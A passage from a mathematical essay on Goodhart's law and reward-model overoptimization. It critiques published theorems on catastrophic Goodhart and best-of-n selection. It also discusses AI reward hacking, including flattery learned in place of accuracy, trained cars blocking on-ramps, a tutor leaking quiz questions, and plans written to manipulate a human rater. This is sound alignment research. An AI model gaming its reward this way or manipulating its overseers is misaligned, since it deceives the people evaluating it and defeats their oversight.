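In this example, average true value is half the average score for every policy that selects on the score alone, so a policy's gain depends on its average score and not on the correlation. The first three rows are therefore not evidence that negative dependence reduces true value. In the last two rows, the policy with a positive correlation gains only half as much as the optimum at the same divergence. The KL-regularized optimum has the highest average score that any policy can reach at its divergence, so it also has the highest average true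 value among these methods.

A developer who could select on V directly would reach 2.75 for the same 3.78 nats. Optimizing the proxy achieves 0.71 times that, and 0.71 is the base correlation between U and V. For any independent normal V and X, the gain in V from the KL-regularized optimum at a fixed divergence equals the gain from a perfect proxy times the base correlation between U and V.

### The error cancels at the KL-regularized optimum

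The KL-regularized optimum weights outputs by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, the average of a product of a function of V and a function of X is the product of the two averages. Average true value at the optimum is therefore

E[V · exp(V/β)] · E[exp(X/β)] / (E[exp(V/β)] · E[exp(X/β)]) = E[V · exp(V/β)] / E[exp(V/β)].

For a given β, the average true value depends only on the base distribution of V, so a proxy with very large errors gives the same average true value as a perfect one. However, a noisier proxy moves the policy further from the base model. If the error in the Gaussian example has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the optimum with β ≈ 0.51 still has an average true value of 1.95, but its divergence rises from 3.78 to 18.9 nats. A developer who adjusts β to hold the divergence at 3.78 nats would reach an average true value of only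 0.87.

The cancellation gives a short proof of Theorem 4 in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, according to which average true value at the optimum grows without limit as β goes to zero, provided that V has no upper bound. Choose any level c and compare outputs with V below c to outputs with V above c + 1. The combined weight of the low group is at most exp(c/β) · P(V < c), and that of the high group is at least exp((c + 1)/β) · P(V > c + 1). The ratio of low to high is then at most

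exp(−1/β) · P(V < c) / P(V > c + 1),

which goes to zero with β. The average within the low group can't fall below its own base level, by the same argument as for the inequality above, so its contribution to the overall average vanishes. All the remaining outputs have a true value of at least c. Since c was arbitrary, average true value eventually exceeds every level.

Kwa and colleagues instead split the optimum's outputs at the median score and bound average true value from below by an expression that contains half of that same average. They then set this half to infinity, which assumes what they are trying to prove. The direct proof shows that their conclusion still holds under the right conditions.

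Those conditions are stricter than the theorem's wording suggests. The cancellation requires E[exp(V/β)] and E[exp(X/β)] to be finite, and for β to go to zero, they must be finite at every positive β. Normal variables meet this requirement, but exponential variables don't, even though they count as light-tailed. Suppose that V is standard normal and that X exceeds x with probability exp(−x) for x ≥ 0. The optimum then exists only for β above 1. As β falls towards 1, the average error, β/(β − 1), grows without limit, while the average true value, 1/β, approaches 1. At β = 1.01, the average error is 101 and the average true value is 0.99.

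### Threshold selection with light and heavy tails

Under threshold selection, an output with true value v passes if its error is at least t − v. If V and X are independent, the kept outputs have the base distribution of V multiplied by

P(X ≥ t − v)

and rescaled to add up to 1. The gain therefore depends on how much a higher true value improves the chance of passing.

At a threshold of 10, an output with V = 2 needs an error above 8 to pass, while an output with V = 0 needs an error above 10. If the error is standard normal, the output with V = 2 is about 80 million times as likely to pass. If the error is exponential with rate 1, it is 7.4 times as likely to pass, at this and every higher threshold. If the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, the output with V = 2 is about twice as likely to pass at a threshold of 10, and only 6% more likely at a threshold of 100. In this last case,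 very strict selection hardly distinguishes good outputs from mediocre ones, because nearly everything that passes has an enormous error, and an error above 100 is almost as likely as an error above 98.

Theorem 6 covers light-tailed errors such as normal errors. It assumes that V and X are independent, that V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows. The average true value of the kept outputs then grows without limit. The proof again compares outputs with V below c to outputs with V above c + 1. An output in the low group needs an error above t − c to pass, while an output in the high group can pass with an error of t − c − 1. As t grows, the assumption about X makes errors above t − c vanishingly rare relative to errors above t − c − 1. V can be light-tailed or heavy-tailed, as long as its mean is finite.

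Theorem 5 covers errors like the last one. It also assumes independence and a finite mean for V, and it has two conditions on the tails:

- X is subexponential, which means that the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely as a single error to exceed a very high level. This is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. Lognormal and power-law errors qualify.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some p > 1, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

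Average true value among the kept outputs then returns to its base level as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues prove this by dividing the possible values of V into four regions, using a boundary h that grows slowly with t. When V is between −h and h, the chance of passing is almost the same for every value, so selection barely changes the distribution of V there. When V is below −h, the output needs an even larger error to pass, and such outputs were rare to begin with. When V is between h and t − h, both V and X must be fairly large, which is much less likely than a single huge error if X is subexponential. When V is above t − h, true value alone nearly reaches the threshold, but the condition on the tail of V makes this too rare to affect the average.

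Because p must exceed 1, a heavier tail in the error than in true value is not enough for catastrophic Goodhart. With power laws, the exponents must differ by more than 1. Suppose that true value V exceeds v with probability 1/v^3.5 and error X exceeds x with probability 1/x³, both starting at 1. The error has the heavier tail, but the exponents differ by only 0.5. At a threshold of 10,000, about 99% of the kept outputs pass because of the error. The other 1% have true values averaging about 14,000, so average true value is still around 140, and it keeps growing with the threshold.

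An exponential error satisfies neither theorem. If the error has rate a, an output with true value v below the threshold passes with probability proportional to exp(av), so the kept outputs have nearly the same distribution of true value as a KL-regularized optimum with β = 1/a. Raising the threshold further has no effect on this distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out this case for a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1. Once the threshold passes 1, the average true value of the kept outputs stays constant at 0.58 for an error of rate 1, slightly above the base average of 0.5, and at 0.90 for an error of rate 10.

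### How quickly a power-law error removes the gain

For a power-law error, a short calculation shows how average true value returns to its base level. Let P(X > x) fall as x^(−α), let V have mean 0 and finite variance, and let its tail be light enough that very large values of V don't matter. At a high threshold, the chance of passing at true value v, relative to the chance at 0, is

P(X ≥ t − v) / P(X ≥ t) ≈ (1 − v/t)^(−α) ≈ 1 + αv/t.

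Weighting V by this factor and averaging gives

average V after selection ≈ α · Var(V) / t.

With α = 3 and a variance of 1, the formula gives 0.3 at a threshold of 10 and 0.06 at a threshold of 50. If V has a mean other than 0, the formula gives the gain above that mean. El-Mhamdi and Hoang get the same result for true value spread evenly between 0 and 1, which has a variance of 1/12, with an average of 1/2 + α/(12t). Their formulas for true value with a power-law tail also agree, provided that this tail is much lighter than the error's.

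The approximation applies only to high thresholds. The next table gives calculated values for a standard normal V and an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for all x ≥ 1.

| Threshold | Share kept | Average V | α · Var(V) / t | Corr(X, V) | Corr(U, V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.5% | 1.28 | 1.00 | −0.58 | −0.16 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.77 | 0.60 | −0.41 | −0.15 |
| 10 | 0.11% | 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.18 | −0.06 |
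| 50 | 0.0008% | 0.06 | 0.06 | −0.03 | −0.01 |

Moderate selection, keeping the top tenth of outputs, raises average true value by more than a standard deviation, but almost all of that gain is lost by the time the threshold reaches 50. In the table, the dependence between X and V is strongest where the gain is largest, and both shrink as the threshold rises further.

Kwa and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in true value when they simulated best-of-n selection with independent V and X. They scaled V to have twice the standard deviation of the error, increased n from 1 to 65,536 and ran 100 trials at each setting. With normal errors, true value rose throughout. They also paired lognormal errors and two kinds of Student t errors with two distributions of V. True value peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of these six cases and at a much larger n in the sixth. With errors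 from the Lévy distribution, whose heavy tail gives it infinite variance, true value never rose significantly above its base level.

The next table compares the limits of threshold selection for a standard normal V as the threshold goes to infinity.

| Error | Corr(X, V) | Corr(U, V) | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | −1 | 0, from above | Grows without limit, roughly as t/2 |
| Exponential, rate 1 | −0.71 | 0 | 1 |
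| Tail of 1/x³ | 0, from below | 0, from below | 0, the base level |

Strong induced dependence therefore doesn't mean that optimization has failed. With normal errors, the correlation of −1 describes only small differences among outputs that all score just above the threshold, and their average true value keeps rising as the threshold rises. With power-law errors, the errors of the kept outputs vary so widely that V explains almost none of the variation. X and V then look nearly independent again because selection no longer affects V.

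### Judging a proxy by its correlation with true value

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use a different criterion for whether a measure has stopped being useful. They keep only the top-scoring share of outputs and examine the correlation between proxy score and true value within that share as it shrinks. If the correlation goes to zero, they call the result a weak Goodhart's law, and if it becomes negative, a strong one. In all but one of their theorems, they assume that the error is independent of true value before selection.

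El-Mhamdi and Hoang's criterion, the correlation of U and V, goes to zero in every row of the limits above, but average true value becomes infinite, settles at 1 or returns to 0, depending on the row. They count normal errors as a very weak Goodhart's law because the correlation vanishes slowly, although their calculations show true value rising steadily.

The contrast is sharper in one of their power-law results, where true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the error has a small minimum, and the threshold is the lowest score that a perfect output can get. As the error shrinks, the correlation of U and V among the kept outputs approaches a negative number, which can be close to −1/2. This meets their criterion for a strong Goodhart's law. Yet average true value approaches its maximum of 1, because nearly all the kept outputs are almost perfect. The correlation concerns only the tiny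 differences between them.

The sign of the correlation still helps predict the effect of further selection. Raising the threshold slightly removes the outputs with the lowest remaining scores. If those outputs have higher true value than the average kept output, removing them lowers the average. When true value tends to fall as the score rises throughout the kept range, the correlation is negative and stricter selection does harm, as in the power-law table from a threshold of 3 upwards. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe maximizing the proxy in such cases as harmful to the goal. For independent errors, the harm is only relative to milder selection, because the inequality proved at the start shows that selection can't do worse on average than no selection.

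Their practical advice also depends on the distributions. They suggest that keeping less than about the top 49% of options may be counterproductive when the base correlation between proxy and true value is 0.9, and less than the top 14% when it is 0.99. This warning comes from cases in which true value has an upper limit and the error has a power-law tail. In the Gaussian example, the base correlation is only 0.71, so the same formula would rule out any selection, but keeping the top 2.3% raises true value by 1.68 standard deviations.

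Their theorem for power-law tails in both V and X needs a correction. It gives a negative correlation whenever the error's tail is heavier, but the proof covers only exponents that differ by more than 1. When the difference is smaller, as in the example with exponents of 3.5 and 3, their covariance formula gives a positive number, which is consistent with the unlimited growth of true value in that case. They had no theorem for evenly spread true value and lognormal errors, but their computations, which they warn may be unreliable, suggested that average true value rises, falls and then rises to a new high. Theorem 5 applies to this case and implies that the average must eventually return to 1/2, whatever happens at intermediate thresholds.

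In a follow-up paper, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call the correlation "only a first check" and classify outcomes mainly by the limit of average true value. A Goodhart's law is benign if the correlation vanishes but true value still goes to its maximum, weak if true value stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if it goes to its minimum. Under these definitions, normal errors become benign, and an independent power-law error with a light-tailed true value, which counted as strong in the 2024 paper, becomes weak. Anyone citing a "strong Goodhart" result should therefore say which definition it uses.

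Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption of independence. For jointly normal V and X with covariance c, they find that average true value above a high threshold t is approximately

t · (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c).

The result assumes that V has a larger variance than X, which guarantees a positive numerator. The numerator is the covariance of U and V in the base distribution, so the result extends to any jointly normal proxy that is positively correlated with true value in that distribution. Without that positive correlation, average true value can fall under optimization even when the tails are light. For example, it falls as −t/4 if Var(V) = 1, Var(X) = 4 and c = −1.5.

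According to Majka and El-Mhamdi, a negative covariance between V and X improves average true value and a positive one reduces it. This is true at a fixed threshold but can reverse when a developer keeps a fixed fraction of outputs. If V has variance 1 and X has variance 0.25, average true value above a high threshold t is about 1.0t with a covariance of −0.25 and 0.71t with a covariance of +0.25. But scores vary more when the covariance is positive, so more outputs pass the same threshold. If the developer keeps the top 2.3% in both cases, average true value is 2.06 with the negative covariance and 2.24 with the positive one.

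With heavy-tailed errors, dependence can remove the guarantee against loss. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, true value V is exponential with an average of 1, and the error X tends to be larger when V is smaller. For one choice of their parameters, the error on its own exceeds x with probability 1/x³. If the error were independent of V, average true value at a threshold of 50 would be about 1.06, slightly above the base level. With their dependence, it is about 0.000008, because errors large enough to pass the threshold occur almost exclusively on outputs with a true value close to zero. V and X each have the same distribution in both cases, so studying the tails alone cannot reveal the difference.

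The result is even worse in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's one theorem that doesn't assume independence, where average true value falls without limit as the threshold rises. The theorem assumes that true value V is at most 0 and has no lower limit. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of V, and only its tail differs, becoming slightly heavier as V falls. Checking the error's mean and variance at each level of V would therefore not reveal the problem.

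## Whether independence holds among the highest-scoring outputs

A check of a reward model can also miss a problem because it covers too few outputs. The theorems assume independence even among outputs that the base model writes once in a million tries. A developer checks a reward model by measuring V on a sample of outputs drawn from some distribution, called the audit distribution. If the sample comes straight from the base model, nearly all of its outputs have middling scores, but optimization moves probability to the highest-scoring outputs.

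Independence is a reasonable first guess for ordinary outputs but less plausible for extreme ones. Some features of an answer, such as correct instructions, raise both its quality and its score, while others, such as a confident tone, raise only the score. If the two kinds vary separately across the base model's answers, V and X are roughly independent. But a feature that is harmless in small amounts can lower quality at the extreme. One reassuring sentence does no harm to an explanation of how to descale a kettle, but an answer with as much reassurance as possible has no room for the explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that outputs with very high errors in trained chatbots similarly have features that raise the score and lower the true value.

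### An error that vanishes on the best outputs

One can work out the earlier footnote example from *Catastrophic Goodhart* exactly. V is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is 0 otherwise. This error is light-tailed and unbiased at every level of V.

Suppose that selection keeps outputs scoring at least t, where t is above 1. An output outside the band passes only if V itself is at least t, which becomes rare roughly as exp(−t²/2). An output inside the band passes if X is at least t − V, which becomes rare only as exp(−t²/8), so the band soon dominates. At a threshold of 6, about one kept output in 1.3 million comes from outside it. With φ for the standard normal density and Z for a standard normal variable, the average true value of the kept outputs is

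[φ(t) + ∫ v φ(v) P(Z ≥ (t − v)/2) dv] / [P(Z ≥ t) + ∫ φ(v) P(Z ≥ (t − v)/2) dv],

where both integrals run from −1 to 1. The table gives this average at several thresholds, along with the result for a wider band and for an independent error with variance 4.

| Threshold | Average V, band [−1, 1] | Average V, band [−3, 3] | Average V, independent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
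| 4 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 1.27 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 1.84 | 2.09 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 2.56 | 4.05 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 2.89 | 10.02 |
| Limit | 1 | 3 | Infinite |

For the first band, the average tends to 1, not to the 0 given in the footnote, because outputs near the top of the band are more likely to pass the threshold t. An output with V = 1 is 12 times as likely to pass as one with V = 0 when t = 10, and about 240,000 times as likely when t = 50. The average approaches 1 slowly, roughly as 1 − 4/t.

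The footnote's point still holds after this correction, because the limit is still finite. But the limit of 1 is above the base average of 0, so the example is not catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense. Moving the band can bring the average below the base average. If the error has variance 4 only when V lies between −2 and −1, the average of V is about −1.26 at a threshold of 6 and tends to −1 as the threshold rises.

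Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a related result for true values with an upper and a lower limit. The error is normal with mean 0, and its standard deviation σ varies continuously with V. If σ is largest at a single true value, average true value under best-of-n tends to exactly that value as n grows, even if it is the worst one possible. The exponent of the normal density shows why:

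−(t − v)² / (2σ²) = −t²/(2σ²) + tv/σ² − v²/(2σ²).

When t is large, the t² term matters most, and it depends only on σ. Very strict selection therefore favours the outputs with the widest spread of errors, and a higher true value helps only among outputs with equal spread. In the footnote's example, no single point has the widest spread, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The same exponent still explains the limit of 1, because the spread is equal throughout the band and selection within it therefore depends on true value.

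Gui and colleagues also simulated errors whose spread shrinks as true value rises. In four of six settings, average true value peaked and then fell by a statistically significant amount before n reached 512, and in the worst of them it ended below the average for random selection. The proxy in one of these four settings had a rank accuracy of 0.828, so a proxy can rank outputs fairly well overall even when its highest scores are a poor guide to true value.

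### A difference that a sample can miss

Widening the footnote's band to [−3, 3] leaves about 27 of 10,000 base outputs with a true value outside it, and only half of those are very good outputs. For outputs inside the band, the error has exactly the distribution that independence would give.

An ordinary test would be unlikely to detect the difference. The correlation between X and V is zero, and the correlation between X² and V², which is sensitive to changes in the error's spread, is −0.013. The standard error of a correlation in a sample of 10,000 is about 0.01, so the result would usually look like noise. A developer who examined the 27 outputs separately would notice that they have no error, but would find no reason to look there from the other 9,973.

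This matters more as selection gets stronger. At a threshold of 6, the average true value is 1.27 instead of 1.34. At a threshold of 10, which about one in 300,000 base outputs passes, it is 1.84 instead of 2.09, a loss of 12%. The gap becomes large only at thresholds that sampling from the base model could not reach. So this violation would do little harm under best-of-n, although it changes the limit from infinity to 3.

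Other violations of independence do harm much sooner. Suppose that true value lies between 0 and 1 and that the top-scoring 1 in 50,000 base outputs are all worthless. A sample of 10,000 outputs has an 82% chance of containing none of them. Best-of-100 picks one 0.2% of the time, and best-of-60,000 picks one 70% of the time.

Gui and colleagues state the general bound. If two reward models have the same average true value at every score rank except within the top fraction δ of outputs, then their results under best-of-n differ by at most

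(highest V − lowest V) · (1 − (1 − δ)^n).

This is small as long as n is much less than 1/δ, so success at a small n is compatible with any behaviour among sufficiently rare outputs.

### How far 10 nats is from the base model

The 60,000 in that example corresponds to a KL divergence of 10 nats. Best-of-n has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which equals 10 when log n ≈ 11, or n ≈ 60,000. Each further nat multiplies n by about 2.7. With n = 10,000, the divergence is 8.2 nats.

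An audit of 10,000 base outputs reveals little about a policy at 10 nats. Best-of-60,000 sampling is at about 10 nats, and six times out of seven, the highest score among its 60,000 separate draws exceeds every score in the audit. Other methods spread their outputs over the scores differently, but for any policy at 10 nats, log w averages 10 over the policy's own outputs. In that sense, a typical output is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely under the policy as under the base model.

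The formula for the divergence of best-of-n is exact only if the same output never turns up twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is otherwise an upper bound. If a base model has just two equally likely outputs with different scores, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1. For n = 60,000, every output must be much rarer than one in 3.6 billion, which is plausible for long answers but not for short ones. Where the formula overestimates the divergence, reaching 10 nats requires an n above 60,000, if that is possible at all.

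### Attempts to weaken the assumption

Since nobody can check independence among outputs this rare, a theorem with a weaker assumption would be useful. Before *Catastrophic Goodhart* appeared, Drake Thomas, one of its three authors, said in a public discussion that he expected similar results to hold under much weaker conditions. He suggested that catastrophic Goodhart might not happen as long as V is reasonably well behaved and the error is light-tailed at every level of V. Thomas Kwa replied with the band example, in which the error is also unbiased, and later said that independence can't be weakened in any obvious way, a position the paper also takes. Kwa's original band doesn't quite refute Drake Thomas's suggestion, because its limit of 1 is above the base average, but the band from −2 to −1 does.

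The counterexample doesn't depend on an error that suddenly vanishes. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models answers as right or wrong, with normally distributed scores in each group. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more widely spread scores, increasing n in best-of-n sampling first raises the share of right answers and eventually lowers it.

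Suppose half of the base answers are right, with a true value of 1 and normally distributed scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The other half are wrong, with a true value of 0 and normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.25. The error is then normal with mean 0 in both groups and differs only in spread. A threshold of 2.5 keeps 4.5% of the answers and raises the share of right ones from 50% to 75%. At a threshold of 5, which one answer in 32,000 passes, the share of right answers is back to 50%. At a threshold of 7, it is 8%.

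The paper estimates the n at which the best wrong score catches up with the best right score as

exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. In this example, the formula gives about 3,000. Direct calculation gives nearly 20,000, because the formula uses a rough approximation for the largest of n normal variables. The estimate is also very sensitive to the difference in spread. If wrong answers had a standard deviation of 1.1, it would be e⁵⁰, far beyond any practical n. A small violation of independence can therefore matter in the limit without affecting any best-of-n selection that a developer could afford.

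These examples also limit the claim in Majka and El-Mhamdi's abstract that dependence does not change the nature of the outcome when true value and error are both light-tailed. Their proof covers only jointly normal V and X, for which the average error can change with V but its spread cannot. In the band and right-or-wrong examples, the spread does change, and average true value no longer approaches its maximum.

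### What would suffice instead

A condition that does work concerns the average true value of base outputs at each score,

G(u) = E[V | U = u].

Selecting on the score doesn't change how V depends on U, so the average true value of the kept outputs is the average of G over their scores. If V has a finite mean and G(u) approaches a limit as u grows, the average true value of outputs above a threshold approaches the same limit as the threshold rises. If G(u) grows without limit, so does the average true value. These results don't require assumptions about independence or tails, although such assumptions can help establish how G behaves.

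For independent standard normal V and X, G(u) = u/2. In the footnote's example, G(u) tends to 1. In general, if the error is normal and independent of V, the slope of G is

G′(u) = Var(V | U = u) / Var(X),

which is never negative, so stricter selection never reduces average true value. Gui and colleagues use this formula and show that the same conclusion holds for every independent error whose log density is concave. They also prove that, as n increases, average true value under best-of-n can't change direction more often than G does. If it rises and then falls, G must fall somewhere too.

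Independence is a poor substitute for this condition, partly because it depends on the units of the score. Suppose V and X are independent and a developer doubles every score. Best-of-n still picks the same outputs because their order hasn't changed, but the error is now 2U − V = V + 2X, which is positively correlated with V and so no longer independent of it. G takes different values at the new scores, but it rises and falls in the same places.

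A well-calibrated reward model's errors aren't independent of true value either. Suppose that outputs scoring u have an average true value of exactly u, so that G(u) = u. This is excellent for optimization, yet the covariance of X and V is Var(U) − Var(V), which is negative unless the reward model is perfect. Dependence between error and true value in the base model is therefore not in itself a reason to expect optimization to fail.

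The condition on G is weaker than independence but still concerns rare outputs, because it describes what happens as u grows. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly concludes that, in training with a KL penalty, errors in the high-reward region matter most, and a reward model that ranks the best outputs accurately is enough to guide training. It gives the example of a reward model that orders all outputs correctly except the best c%, whose order it reverses. With c = 1, very strong selection would converge on outputs at the 99th percentile of quality. These are worse than the best outputs but still a large improvement on the base model, so the damage depends on how low G falls as well as on whether it falls.

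### Evidence from reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the scores of a separate "gold" reward model as true value and found that optimizing a proxy too far reduced the gold score, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n. The best-of-n result is more informative here because best-of-n selects on the proxy score alone. Independent normal errors can't produce such a decline, so the proxy's errors must have depended on the gold score, been non-normal, or both.

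Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the more likely explanation, since the open reward models they examined appeared to have light-tailed scores. They acknowledge in a footnote that the OpenAI reward models in the earlier experiments may instead have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models too.

Gui and colleagues tested four reward models on mathematics problems. For each problem, the chatbot Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers, and the true value of an answer was 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. When the reward models scored each answer together with its question, none showed a statistically significant decline in correctness as n rose to 256. When they scored each answer without the question, correctness with the Tulu reward model peaked at n = 4 on MATH-500, the harder of the two problem sets, and had fallen by 6 percentage points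 at n = 256. Tulu's top-scoring 1% of answers were correct 3 percentage points less often than the average answer.

Gui and colleagues ran a wider test with 32 answers per prompt, five kinds of task and several reward models. They found that such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. These results are encouraging for moderate selection, but best-of-32 is only 2.5 nats from the base model, and best-of-256 is only about 4.5 nats from it.

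## When the optimizer does more than select on the score

Best-of-n changes an output's probability only according to its score. For any one prompt, it therefore leaves G(u), the average true value of outputs scoring u, unchanged from the base model. Reinforcement learning can raise or lower G(u), because it can favour one output over another with the same score or move a policy towards outputs that the base model almost never wrote. A system that acts on the world can also change the true value that goes with a given score.

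### Outputs that the base model almost never produces

The reweighting function w is undefined for any output the base model never produces, because its formula divides by zero there. This can't happen with a chatbot that gives every possible text some probability, but a text with a base probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰ is still effectively new, and no sample of practical size from the base model will contain it.

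Selection on the score could in principle produce such a text, but it would also produce all the other texts with the same score, in their base proportions. Reinforcement learning searches outward from what the policy already writes. It can settle on one unusual kind of high-scoring text without trying the others, and if that kind is worse than the others, G(u) falls.

Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The true objective is a short total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive, high average speeds go with short commutes. But cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic then moves freely and average speed rises, while the commutes of people stuck on the ramps grow without limit. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely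 on an on-ramp, so records of human driving contain almost no information about how average speed relates to commuting time when a ramp is blocked.

### Preferences between outputs with the same score

A learning algorithm may favour one of two outputs even when the reward scores them equally. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa (2023) mention this as a weakness of their model in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a forum post that later grew into the *Catastrophic Goodhart* paper. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts a network in small steps and has many inductive biases, meaning it tends to reach some solutions rather than others. For instance, a chatbot might learn to flatter more easily than it learns to get facts right.

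In the coin example, selection kept the three kinds of output that score at least 1, in equal proportions. A training method could reach the same distribution of scores but favour outputs that score 1 through error over outputs that score 1 through true value.

| Policy | P(V=0, X=1) | P(V=1, X=0) | P(V=1, X=1) | Average U | Average V | Corr(X, V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
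| Selection on the score | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 0.67 | −0.50 |
| Error favoured 3 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| Error favoured 9 to 1 | 3/5 | 1/15 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 0.40 | −0.33 |

The last three policies have identical scores, so a developer who monitored only the score could not tell them apart. But the share of good outputs among those scoring 1 falls from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/10. In the last row, average true value is below its base level of 0.50, which selection on the score can't cause when V and X are independent in the base model. The developer couldn't use the correlation between X and V as a warning either, because it moves closer to zero as true value falls.

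KL divergence does differ between these cases, at 0.29 nats for selection, 0.37 for the 3-to-1 preference and 0.53 for the 9-to-1 preference. The score distribution accounts for 0.29 nats in each case, and any remainder comes from shifting probability between outputs with equal scores. This may help explain why, in experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that Thomas and Kwa cite, reinforcement learning moved much further from the base model than best-of-n did for a given amount of optimization.

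Extra divergence isn't necessarily harmful, though. Suppose a chatbot starts opening every answer with a greeting that the base model used once in a thousand answers. That alone adds 6.9 nats of divergence, even if the greeting affects neither score nor quality.

### Actions that change what a score is worth

So far, each output has had a fixed true value and a fixed error, and optimization has changed only how likely each output is. A system that acts on the world can also change the true values and errors.

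Suppose a school judges a tutoring program by its students' marks in a weekly quiz, and V is how much the students learn. At first, lessons that teach more lead to higher marks. Then a trained version of the program starts sending students the quiz questions in advance. A mark of 90%, which used to indicate a good grasp of the subject, may now indicate nothing. Once the questions circulate, even a lesson the program hasn't changed leads to higher marks than before, so its error has grown.

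Describing outputs more fully can often restore fixed values. If an "output" includes both the lesson and whether the questions have leaked, each combination again has one V and one X. The problem is then unfamiliar outputs, because the base version of the program almost never produced lessons with leaked questions. This approach works only if the description includes everything that affects the score or the true value.

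### Proxies that work in one domain

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, made a similar objection in a review of Thomas and Kwa's post. She welcomed the use of mathematics but considered independence implausible in the cases people usually worry about. In her view, people choose a proxy because it approximates true value well in some ordinary domain, but in another domain the two may be unrelated, or one may fall as the other rises.

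Smiles on human-looking faces, for example, usually indicate happy people. But in a world with many more lifelike dummies than people, you couldn't learn anything about happiness by counting smiles. Kosoy's other example, taken from the post itself, is a human expert rating plans for making AI safe. A sufficiently smart expert can usually judge a plan well, but not if the plan contains superhumanly clever manipulation. Kosoy didn't expect the resulting error to behave anything like independent noise.

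The consequences of the objection depend on whether the base distribution includes the second domain. If one in a million base plans is manipulative, with a high rating and a low true value, V and X are already dependent in the base model. Selection on the rating will eventually favour manipulative plans, but G(u) won't change, and in principle we could detect that G(u) falls at high ratings from an enormous sample of base plans. If the base model can't write manipulative plans and training teaches it to, G(u) changes, and we couldn't detect the danger from any sample of base plans.

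Kosoy also suggested a more realistic model in which the optimizer first learns an approximation F of the proxy U and then optimizes F instead. This could add its own Goodhart effect. Two outputs with the same U may differ in F, so an optimizer that selects strictly on F can still favor one over the other.

### An optimizer that has to compensate

A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* described how the relation between ratings and quality can change even when no scores are extreme. People judge research partly by its source, so a machine's paper is penalized for something the machine can't control. If the paper still gets a good rating, something in it must have made up for the penalty, and so it differs from the typical highly rated paper.

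Suppose a paper's rating is the sum of its quality, its presentation and the reputation of its source, and that these are independent standard normal variables among human papers. Quality then accounts for a third of the rating on average, so human papers rated 4 have an average quality of 1.33. Now suppose the machine's reputation is fixed at −2. Its papers then need quality and presentation that add up to 6 to be rated 4. If the machine's papers vary in both as much as human papers do, their average quality at that rating is 3. But if the machine varies presentation more easily than quality, with a standard deviation of 2 for presentation and 0.5 for quality, the average is only 0.35.

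So compensation can make a given rating worth more or less, depending on which of the remaining routes is easier. A developer who learned from human papers what a rating of 4 is worth would be wrong in both cases. (Selection among the machine's own papers would still leave their G(u) unchanged. The mistake is to take G(u) from a different population.)

Another commenter thought this was just high scores coming from unusual outputs. The first commenter replied that high scores aren't necessary, and the calculation supports this. At an ordinary rating of 0, human papers have an average quality of 0, while the machine's papers average 1 in the first case and 0.12 in the second.

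### Garrabrant's four types

The commenters were using Scott Garrabrant's classification of four ways in which optimizing a proxy can fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) develops it in more detail.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for error | Independent normal V and X |
| Extremal | Outputs with extreme scores differ in kind from those on which people observed the relation | Lifelike dummies with smiles |
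| Causal | Someone raises the score by a route that doesn't raise true value | Leaked quiz questions |
| Adversarial | Another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends | A plan written to manipulate the expert who rates it |

The theorems about independent error belong to the regressional type. Causal failure requires an intervention, which goes beyond selection. Economist Charles Goodhart's original formulation, which Manheim and Garrabrant quote in a footnote, was about intervention. It described statistical regularities that collapse when people try to use them for control.

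Extremal failure can occur whether the optimizer only selects on the score or does more, so knowing that a failure is extremal isn't enough to tell whether G(u) has changed. The two cases of manipulative plans show this. The classification also has no separate category for a learning algorithm that prefers some outputs to others with the same score. The commenter who described compensation thought it resembled causal failure but wasn't quite the same, because it was unclear whether anyone was intervening on the ratings.

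### How Thomas and Kwa defend the model

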